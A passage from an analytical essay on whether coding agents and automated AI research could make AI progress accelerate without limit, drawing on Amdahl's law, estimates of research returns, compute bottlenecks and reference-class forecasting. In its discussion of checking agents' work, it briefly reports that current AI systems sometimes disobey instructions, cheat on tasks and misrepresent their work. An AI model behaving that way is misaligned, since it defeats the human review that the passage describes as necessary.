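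Karpathy's reply refutes the simplest form of Patel's argument. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations by hand, and machines replaced them completely. A technology can therefore be labour in an ordinary sense without making growth accelerate. But those machines did only one kind of work. People still had to decide what to calculate and what to do with the answer, so the supply of people continued to limit progress. Patel meant a system that could do the remaining work too, including any new jobs it created. No computer in that history could do this, so the history can't show that such a system would also arrive without making growth accelerate.

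Patel's argument does not cover present-day agents; he said he was not talking about coding bots. Earlier in the interview, he said that when machines do 99% of a job, the last 1% becomes incredibly valuable because it delays everything else. By that reasoning, an agent that can do almost everything a researcher does is not yet an extra researcher.

Extra people would also learn from experience. In 2025 Karpathy listed this among the things agents could not do, since they would not remember what they were told. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested a partial remedy in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*. They let five agents keep their files and conversations from one machine-learning task to the next, and compared them with identical agents that started afresh each time. Experience made the agents quicker but hardly improved their final results. A quarter of the way through the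 time allowed, the agents with experience were 24 points ahead on a 100-point scale, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points.

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers, so a much larger workforce could speed it up substantially. This is reasonable, but a company that gained millions of researchers would run short of chips for their experiments, whereas one that lost most of its researchers would have idle chips.

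### How a difference of degree can become a difference of kind

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI may differ from earlier tools with feedback in how much of the work on its successor it could do. Amdahl's law shows how even a smooth series of tools, like Karpathy's, could lead to such a change.

Suppose that a research project takes people 1,000 hours and needs all of its tasks in fixed proportions, and that automated tasks take no time. In the last column, automated tasks still take some time because people have to check the work, which takes them a tenth as long as doing it themselves.

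| Share of the work automated | Hours left for people to do | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 500 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 100 | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 10 | 100 | 9.2 |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human time | 10 |

If people spend no time checking the automated work, automating the first half of research doubles its speed. Going from 98% to 99% also doubles it, from 50 times the original speed to 100 times. Steady progress in automation can therefore have modest effects for years and then enormous ones. In August, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research. Even if that share took no human time, automating one more percentage point would make research only 1.4% faster. A company at this stage would see much the same gradual gains from agents as from earlier tools.

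Buying more chips to run agents cannot make the project in this example any faster as long as one necessary task needs a person. At 100%, when no task does, the size of the workforce depends on chips instead of hiring. No compiler or library could have made chips a substitute for hiring in this way, however good it became. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, a single leading company's computing power could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands.

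The last column shows why a compiler's predictability is such an advantage. If people have to check everything, the speed-up can never exceed ten, even when agents do all of the work. At 99% automation, halving the checking time would raise the speed-up from 9.2 to 16.8, while automating the last 1% would raise it only to 10, so making agents more reliable would be worth more than giving them new abilities.

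Agents can take over some of the checking, as Claude already does when it reviews code at Anthropic. But people can safely leave the checking to agents only if the reviewing agents are more trustworthy than the ones they review, and Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. The example also leaves out the time that experiments take. A large training run can last three months or more, and it would take just as long if a company had no human researchers.

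## Is the feedback from AI to AI research strong enough to sustain acceleration?

In the model of research, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips only if the feedback strength multiplied by the returns to research effort (θ × r) is greater than 1. Nobody has measured either number well, but economists have made rough estimates for the present, when people still do much of the research, and for a future in which AI does all of it.

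### While people still do part of the research

Cunningham and colleagues express the threshold in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. It scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code. The calculation has three steps:

1. Algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, which means they need a third as much computing power to reach a given level of capability. Research effort, counting both staff and chips, has also roughly tripled each year. In the long run, then, 1% more research effort has gone with 1% more efficiency.
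2. Among past models, 1% more computing power for training has gone with a gain of about 0.065 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more efficiency does the same.
3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points have to raise research effort by the 1% that produced them. That works out at 1/0.065, or about 15% per point.

Anthropic would therefore have met the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive. To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's research staff reported in the spring and spread it over the 16 points since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That gives about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). They conclude that the feedback is too weak for runaway progress but seems to be getting stronger.

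The fourfold uplift is the least reliable input, and even Anthropic thinks it is too high. It comes from a staff poll about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The poll also measured what people get done, but the threshold is for all research effort, including experiments. By Redwood Research's formula, a fourfold uplift raises research output only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point.

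But an average over 16 points could hide feedback that has already crossed the threshold. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be 19%. This assumption is extreme, but Cunningham and colleagues think each point now adds more than it used to. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

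The threshold is uncertain too. It is based on a threefold annual gain in efficiency, which is an estimate for pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold for the whole development process. With everything else unchanged, the threshold would be 18% for a 2.5-fold gain and 7% for a tenfold gain, and the recent 9% would already exceed the lower figure. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

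A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues cite provides some direct evidence that part of the feedback loop is weak. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human labour costs an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed, and its returns diminish much more slowly. The agents' results come from a single run, but they suggest that spending more on today's agents soon stops producing better algorithms.

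### If AI did all the research

Once no task needs a person, the research workforce grows as the software becomes more efficient. If an AI system becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many copies of it on the same chips. If the extra copies are as useful as the first ones, the feedback strength is 1. Progress then keeps accelerating as long as r is above 1.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r for three fields by comparing growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. The central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, but the intervals for computer vision (0.73 to 2.09) and reinforcement learning (0.38 to 2.71) extend well below one.

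Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Language models use shortcuts between layers that came from computer vision, yet papers on computer vision don't count as language research. Ho and Whitfill therefore also tried data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. Computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff about 2.3-fold and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. If computing power gets two thirds of the weight, these figures give an r of about 0.96. But this method ignores all the research done outside the company.

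Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had made a similar case a few months earlier in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They relied mainly on an estimate that r is 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and also listed central estimates from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. They pointed out that progress could be very fast even if r is below the threshold. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling of software quality after full automation takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but the first five still fit into ten months and make the software about 30 times better.

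Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate above the threshold. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. With a feedback strength of 1, the growth rate of software quality, A, is proportional to A^(1.40 − 1.01), or A^0.39. Every doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, roughly today's pace, the second takes 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as now.

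The λ of 1.40 is oddly high. It means that twice as many researchers make 2.6 times as much progress, even though researchers working in parallel usually duplicate some of each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same would lengthen the time from 17 months to about 23. The starting pace, however, is conservative, because replacing thousands of researchers with the equivalent of millions would probably speed up the first doubling too.

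The assumption that the feedback strength, θ, is 1 matters more. With the same averages, growth accelerates only if θ is greater than β/λ, which is 1.01/1.40, or about 0.72. The table illustrates how much the results depend on θ, with the first doubling held at 4.5 months.

| Feedback strength | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Doublings needed |
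|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% longer | Never | – |
| 0.72 | The same | Never | – |
| 0.8 | 7% shorter | 55 months | 30 |
| 0.9 | 16% shorter | 25 months | 13 |
| 1 | 24% shorter | 17 months | 9 |

Thirty doublings would make the software about a billion times better, and it might well reach physical limits before then. Feedback slightly above the threshold could therefore look much like steady growth for as long as the growth lasted.

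Cunningham and colleagues calculate 9% per point, which corresponds to a feedback strength of just under 0.6. Their figures imply that r is 1, so feedback strength would have to reach 1 to sustain acceleration. With Ho and Whitfill's higher r, it would have to reach only 0.72, or about 11% per point. Feedback in spring 2026 was too weak by either calculation, but the shortfall was much smaller with the higher r.

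### More copies or better researchers?

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops the assumption that a million extra copies of a mediocre researcher amount to one excellent researcher. It distinguishes efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of computing power on tasks it can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In this model, runaway progress requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit progress, while improving capability alone spreads a fixed workforce of AI systems over more and more tasks. The share of work left to people must keep shrinking quickly, but it doesn't have to reach zero.

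Tadepalli estimates r separately for efficiency and capability. For efficiency, he divides annual log growth in efficiency (0.92) by annual log growth in research staff (0.86), which gives 1.07. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizons. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. After adjusting for the part of the trend that comes from larger training runs, he gets 3.45.

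Both figures are above one, but their 95% intervals include values below one (0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability). When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since he chose the ranges to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty, more than all the other inputs combined.

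The capability figure is probably too optimistic. It is based on the assumption that a task's length determines whether AI can do it, and METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers. METR has found models weaker at judgement than at coding, so the last tasks left to humans may be short decisions that remain hard to automate for a long time.

### Researchers need chips for their experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the chips that experiments need, and full automation would not supply any more of them.

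Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power in research. They studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to staff and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee. On a simple reading, the two are easy substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress from accelerating.

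But the companies' best models also grew, so experiments near their size took more computing power each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, extra researchers add nothing unless they can run more experiments.

We can't tell from the data which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, which is the input the second version is supposed to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power and final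 training runs took 10%.

The main reply is that researchers can test ideas on small models and extrapolate to larger ones. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolations from very small models already work and that more research could improve them. An elasticity of zero is also hard to reconcile with the doubling at Anthropic, as Davidson argued.

Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. More labour always helps, but r must be multiplied by labour's weight in research. They put that weight at about one third, which brings all their central estimates below 1. Redwood Research's weight of 0.55 would reduce r less. The table applies both weights to the estimates above.

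| Estimate of r | No limit from chips | Labour's weight 0.55 | Labour's weight one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.04 | 0.63 |
| Average used by Chan and colleagues | 1.39 | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| OpenAI data | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Only one of the eight adjusted figures is above one, which is a serious objection to runaway progress from software alone but a much weaker one to very fast progress. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a formula in which chips are an even stricter limit, with an elasticity of about 0.83. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superhuman AI researchers would still make software progress about 30 times as fast. That would be a level gain, like FORTRAN's, but more than ten times as large as the cost saving at General Motors.

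### Some algorithms pay off only at scale

The estimates of r come from years when training runs were growing rapidly, and some of the gains attributed to better algorithms may have depended on that growth. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained Transformers and the older LSTMs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. If companies had stopped adding chips, most of the Transformer's advantage would never have appeared. Chan and colleagues accept that this probably makes existing estimates of r too high for a world with fixed computing power.

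*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work at the University of Chicago that points to the same conclusion. It reports that the improvements that help most in large models also take the most computing power to find and test.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula, in which capability is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, but quality counts only up to the amount of computing power. With 100 units of computing power, raising quality from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further has no effect unless computing power also increases.

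They reply that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because they were working at large scale. Only academics with small budgets had much reason to look for methods that make ever better use of a fixed number of chips. An AI workforce that could not get more chips would have a strong reason to look for them. This is plausible, but there is little record of this kind of progress, so historical values of r would be a poor guide to how much the AI workforce would find.

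### How many researchers can work at once?

The standard model has no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Taken literally, it implies that enough of them could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) uses this example to argue that models should also include the technology for dividing up research and combining the results. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and training partly consists of calculations that must be done in order. A million AI researchers would also have to avoid duplicating one another's plans, which is hard for copies of one model because their biases are so similar.

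The outcome then depends on how fast this technology improves. If it keeps up with the growing workforce, the usual condition on r still applies. If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than AI technology as a whole, progress still runs away, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support steady growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise forever.

Trammell still expects automated research to produce an explosion. New copies of an AI system need no training to join a project, and they can share code and experiment logs instantly, so the switch from people to AI could sharply increase the number of researchers who can work together. Developers may also learn to make the copies more varied. But nobody has measured how quickly that limit rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same task, such as speeding up NanoGPT's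 training, and recording when extra agents stop helping.

### Training runs take months

In the 17-month calculation, the third doubling takes less time than a three-month training run, and the ninth takes about two weeks. Companies could not train a new model from scratch for every doubling unless training became much faster.

Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this. A company can repeatedly improve an existing model after its main training, and more efficient algorithms can shorten that training. But efficiency gains used to shorten training can't also be used to make models better, so the feedback gets weaker.

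A simple case gives an estimate of how much training time weakens the feedback. Suppose that companies shorten their training runs in step with the doublings, and that researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the effective computing power in each run. With λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, the feedback strength settles at (1 + β)/(1 + λ), or 0.84. That is still above 0.72, so in this case training time delays the acceleration but does not prevent it. Progress would become ten times as fast after about 38 months instead of 17. The result assumes that runs can keep getting shorter, which is doubtful for the parts that have to happen in order.

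### Lambert's case for brakes

Nathan Lambert, who has worked on open language models such as Tülu 3, doubts that formulas like these describe AI research at all. In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), he responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automation eventually makes AI research more than 100 times as fast. He argued that such speeds would be possible only if the hard part were writing code and using chips efficiently. In his experience, much of the work consists of looking through data, building intuition and making risky bets. For example, his team added a small set of artificial examples of following instructions to Tülu 3's training data, though no score had suggested doing so, and the model unexpectedly got better at mathematics.

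Lambert updated the argument in March 2026 in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*. He accepted that AI was automating engineering and would automate basic model research, but he expected friction to keep progress closer to a straight line than an exponential. He wrote that agents are good at improving one number, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. He argued that a researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but that few people could think of useful tasks for 300. He also expected companies to be reluctant to let AI systems decide on their own how to use billions of dollars' worth of computing power. During his doctorate, he had seen similar excitement about AutoML, which never changed how he worked.

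A published response to the 2025 essay pointed out that *AI 2027* did not attribute the largest gains to coding. In the scenario, perfect automated programmers speed up research about fivefold, and larger speedups come only after AI systems surpass people at all of research, including its messy parts. This also addresses the point about 300 tasks, because a system that good would think of its own tasks. The response also questioned whether companies would hold back computing power. If AI researchers were making rapid progress, the savings from running models more cheaply could pay for their experiments. Lambert replied that he expected severalfold gains in research speed to come from computing power rather than ability, and that he did not think current training was producing the scientific reasoning and intuition researchers need.

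The disagreement is mostly about whether training on tasks with checkable answers will also produce good research judgement. The evidence from 2026 is mixed: Claude's judgement improved in Anthropic's tests but seldom beat a researcher's good decisions. Lambert's 2025 forecast that AI would bring no "obvious acceleration" now looks wrong for Anthropic, where METR found that progress had doubled. His 2026 argument allows for such a large gain, because it is about whether the gains will keep growing.

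## How much can the record of earlier tools tell us about the next one?

Five kinds of programming tool have arrived without runaway progress. How much this should lower expectations of the sixth depends on whether those five are the right cases to count. It is tempting to rely on the record alone because the feedback strength and the returns to research effort are both so uncertain.

### One case, many classes

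Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man will live to 80. It could check what share of 60-year-old men have lived that long. But this man smokes, which suggests a lower figure, and runs marathons, which suggests a higher one. The insurer may have records of only three 60-year-old smokers who ran marathons. It faces the reference class problem, because a broad class includes many men who are not much like him and a narrow class includes too few men to estimate from.

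In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every leading account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem, though many people had thought it affected only those who define probability as a frequency. He answered that a probability is always relative to some set of conditions, so the man has one chance as a smoker and another as a runner, and neither is simply "his" chance. The insurer still has to decide which one to use in setting his premium.

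Roth and Tolbert's *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case. An insurer with thousands of customers can compare its predictions with what happened and correct them. Whether coding agents will set off runaway progress is a single case, so nobody can correct predictions about it this way.

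A coding agent belongs to several different classes, because it is a programming tool, a technology that replaces some labour, an invention that helps people invent, and perhaps an addition to the research workforce.

### Forecasting from past cases

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned the value of past cases from a project in the 1970s. As he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, his team had spent about a year designing a school course on judgement and decision-making when he asked everyone to estimate how much longer a draft of the textbook would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, who had been as optimistic as everyone else, how similar teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had all taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later, and nobody ever used the textbook.

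Kahneman calls the accuracy of that second forecast a fluke. He defends the method more generally, arguing that past cases show roughly where the answer lies "if the reference class is properly chosen". In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that people tend to treat their own problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The American Planning Association has encouraged planners to use reference classes alongside traditional methods, particularly for non-routine projects, according to *From Nobel Prize to project management*.

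People who build programming tools have been too optimistic, as Kahneman's team was. Backus's group badly underestimated how long the FORTRAN compiler would take, and AutoML fell short of its supporters' hopes. This record is a good reason to be sceptical when the makers of coding agents say that their tool is different. But forecasters can also expect too little, as the AI Futures Project did with the speed-up at Anthropic.

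Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called a forecast from a reference class of similar past cases the "outside view". The main criticism is that people claim the authority of this method without using it. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, complained that the term had spread to many other things, including extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he saw involved a reference class. Someone had told him that because nobody has ever seen AI take off, people can understand it only by taking the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, since reference classes would be much more useful if there had been many past take-offs.

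He wanted people to name the method they were using. In his stricter sense, a reference class needs a large sample of closely similar cases, and a comparison without one is an analogy. By that standard, the argument from earlier tools is an analogy. Karpathy's version also extrapolates a trend, the economy's 2% growth. That trend rests on far more data than the comparison between tools, but it is less closely related to AI research.

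A reviewer of the essay replied that misuse is a poor reason to give up a useful term and that taking the outside view had often improved their predictions. Another reader thought the distinction was still worth keeping because one family of methods is for finding patterns and the other for finding mechanisms. Here, the pattern is that five tools did not lead to runaway progress, and weak feedback is a mechanism that could explain it. If that explanation is right, the pattern should continue only as long as the feedback stays weak.

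### What five failures are worth

The simplest way to turn the record into a number is Laplace's rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Suppose every tool has the same unknown chance p of setting off runaway progress, and that before seeing any tools we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. The probability of five failures in a row is (1 − p)⁵, so values of p that make five failures likely now get more weight. The weighted average of p is

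∫ p(1 − p)⁵ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁵ dp = (1/42) / (1/6) = 1/7

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After n failures the rule gives 1/(n + 2), so the sixth tool has a chance of 1 in 7, or about 14%.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the same rule to the arrival of AGI and found two severe problems with it. The first is that it starts at a probability of 1/2 when there have been no failures, so in 1954 it would have given FORTRAN an even chance of setting off runaway progress. It would also have given a 5 in 6 chance that at least one of the five tools would do so, which hardly anyone could have believed.

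The second problem is deciding what counts as a trial. Davidson found that the rule would have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within the first ten years of research if each year counts as a trial, and 99% if each month does. Tools are just as hard to count. Karpathy's series also includes search engines and code editors, and adding them lowers the chance for the next tool from 1 in 7 to 1 in 9. Counting Theano, TensorFlow and PyTorch separately lowers it to 1 in 11.

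Davidson solves this by choosing a more sensible chance of success for the first trial, based on common sense and similar past projects. If that chance is 1 in N, a simple version of his formula gives a chance of 1 in (N + n) on the next trial after n failures.

| Chance given to the first tool | Chance for the sixth, after five failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1 in 7 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 15 |
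| 1 in 100 | 1 in 105 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,005 |

Five failures should greatly change the mind of someone who expected runaway progress from the start, but hardly affect someone who already thought it unlikely. In the lower rows, nearly all of the scepticism was there before the first tool. Similarly, in Davidson's framework, the failure to build AGI by 2020 was not strong evidence that it would stay out of reach until 2036.

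All of these calculations assume that a compiler and a coding agent have the same chance of causing runaway progress. We can avoid that assumption by comparing explanations according to how probable each one makes the record of five failures. If every large productivity tool had an even chance of causing runaway progress, the probability of five failures would be ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32. If only a tool that does nearly all research tasks can cause it, five failures were certain, because none of these tools came close to doing that. The table adds two more explanations and gives each of the four a starting probability of 25%. To get the last column, we multiply each starting probability by the probability of five failures under that explanation, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%.

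| Explanation | Probability of five failures | Probability of the explanation afterwards (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Any large productivity tool has an even chance | 3% | 1% |
| Any large productivity tool has a chance of 1 in 20 | 77% | 28% |
| Only a tool that does nearly all research tasks can do it | 100% | 36% |
| No tool can do it | 100% | 36% |

The record is strong evidence against the first explanation, though few people have ever believed that one. It cannot show which of the last two is right, since both predict what happened. Evidence from more compilers would not help either. People who accept the third explanation may still disagree about whether coding agents will ever do nearly all research tasks.

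The third explanation fits every case in the record, but this is weak support, because anyone can protect a theory by making an exception for the one case that nobody has tested yet. The theory needs support from outside the record, and it has some. In 1965, Good was already writing about machines that surpass people at every intellectual task. This was long before AutoML or autocomplete existed, so the idea was not invented to explain away their results. Amdahl's law also explains why the tasks left to people would limit progress until very few remained.

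The five failures are also not independent. Google's search for Primer relied on TensorFlow, for example, and Copilot was trained on code that people had written with earlier tools. More importantly, all five probably failed for much the same reason, which is that people still had to do the rest of the research. If one shared cause explains every failure, the record is closer to one trial than to five. Laplace's rule then gives the next tool a 1 in 3 chance of succeeding, and the evidence against the even-chance explanation falls from 32:1 to 2:1.

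People also chose these cases in hindsight, knowing that none of the tools had set off runaway progress. They could easily have added debuggers, spreadsheets or any other program that nobody expected to cause it.

### Past tools are already in the trend

Like Karpathy, Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, starts from the steady growth of the US economy, at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, semiconductors and the internet all arrived in that period. In an article quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones notes that many such inventions also automated part of the work of finding new ideas, for instance through better scientific instruments.

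In slides for a talk, Jones suggests that growth may have stayed steady because these inventions kept it from slowing down. If so, AI could be the latest great idea that lets the economy keep growing at 2% for a while longer.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much automation has contributed to the trend. They studied productivity growth in American private business, meaning the growth in output that more labour and capital cannot explain. They calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving since 1950 but had never taken over any new tasks. By 2023, 87% of the productivity growth would have been lost. The exact figure deserves some caution because they relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research to work out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

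A forecast that extends the past trend in AI progress already includes the effect of new tools. Suppose that AI algorithms have been improving by 30% a year, and that 5 of those percentage points came from each year's new tools. Adding another 5 points for the next tool would count it twice. If the next tool is as useful as the earlier ones, progress stays at 30%, and if no more tools arrive, it falls to 25%. But a tool that contributes 15 points raises it to 40%. The record therefore gives us good reason to expect that tools like the earlier ones will sustain the trend, but we can't tell from it whether coding agents will be about as useful as those tools were.

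Syverson (2026) writes that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, made productivity grow faster. This is compatible with Jones's steady 2% growth if each acceleration faded, as it does in the model of research when a single tool arrives. An average over 150 years would hide most of the effect of these temporary accelerations.

In testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, Rinehart (2026) distinguished between "dynamos" and "microscopes". A dynamo is a technology whose broad effects appear only after companies reorganise their work around it. A microscope is an invention that improves the process of invention and could raise the long-run growth rate. Rinehart thinks generative AI looks like both.

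The record of earlier tools includes microscopes and other research instruments as well as dynamos. Researchers have used such instruments for centuries, yet Jones points out that growth in the United States stayed at 2%. This is some evidence that a tool can improve research without accelerating growth. There are far fewer examples of tools that improve their own successors. Lenat's Eurisko was one, but it stalled. Srikanth and colleagues present a self-improving research agent as a way to counter the falling returns to R&D spending, but their test of whether its gains would lead to further gains was inconclusive. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such tools succeed.

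### Other classes the next tool could belong to

When several reference classes seem relevant, Davidson recommends working out what each implies and weighting them by how closely they match the case. He found that people could reasonably disagree about the weights. For coding agents, there are at least three plausible reference classes besides earlier programming tools.

If agents become good enough to count as researchers, the closest precedent may be the growth of the research workforce. Jones (2023) argues in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* that long-run growth in living standards depends on growth in the number of people searching for ideas worldwide. If this precedent holds, progress will be rapid for as long as the workforce keeps growing rapidly. But the precedent gives no reason to expect runaway progress, because American research effort has soared since the 1930s and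 economic growth has not accelerated.

The record of earlier tools is a poor match for AI-driven AI research in two ways, which have opposite effects on the expected pace of progress. Better research did little to increase the supply of human researchers, who took decades to raise and educate, whereas more efficient AI software directly increases the supply of AI researchers. But laboratories and equipment usually expanded along with the human workforce, and the supply of chips for experiments might not keep up with the number of AI researchers.

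Patel offered a version of this precedent in the interview with Karpathy. He pointed out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen, which had many people and little capital, grew by more than 10% a year for decades. He acknowledged that this was catch-up growth. The cities could adopt technology that already existed elsewhere, but a leading AI company has nobody to copy.

Karpathy preferred the precedent of human computers, people who did calculations for a living until machines took over all of that work. Jones notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though the computer can invert it almost instantly.

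Jones calls such remaining tasks "weak links", because they limit the result however well everything else goes. They explain why Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, was wrong when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

Judging by this class of tools, we should expect large gains in the level of output. In an illustrative calculation by Jones, reported by Conversable Economist, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The comparison fits today's agents fairly well because people still choose the research goals, but it would fit badly if agents chose them too. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would make growth accelerate, although he expects that most of the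 weak links would have to be removed first.

Patel's main precedent was the Industrial Revolution, when economic growth rose tenfold, from 0.2% to 2% a year. An economy takes nearly 350 years to double at 0.2% and 35 years at 2%. Another tenfold rise would cut this to less than four years. The Industrial Revolution shows that growth rates can rise a great deal and then level off, since growth has not kept accelerating for the past 150 years. It is therefore a weaker precedent for runaway progress than for much faster progress.

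It also makes the five failures look less reassuring. Patel observed that someone looking closely at 1770 or 1870 would not have found one key invention behind the change. A sceptic during the Industrial Revolution could have examined the new machines one at a time and correctly reported that none had transformed economic growth by itself.

But it is a single case, the data from before it began are poor, and it happened to whole economies over many decades. The economist Robin Hanson has treated farming, industry and AI as a series of jumps in growth. One reader of Kokotajlo's essay thought calling this an "outside view" overstated the strength of the reasoning.

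The choice of reference class can matter more than anything else in a forecast. Jones and Tonetti simulated future growth twice with their model. When they based the speed of automation on private business as a whole, growth reached only 2.5% a year by 2075. When they based it on the computer industry, where automation has been much faster, incomes became infinite around 2060. Growth accelerated in both simulations because automation produced new ideas that led to more automation, but it exploded only once machines had taken over the last weak links. AI research happens mostly on computers, so the computer industry is probably the closer match. The broader record seems a better guide for the farms, hospitals and building sites that make up much of the rest of the economy.
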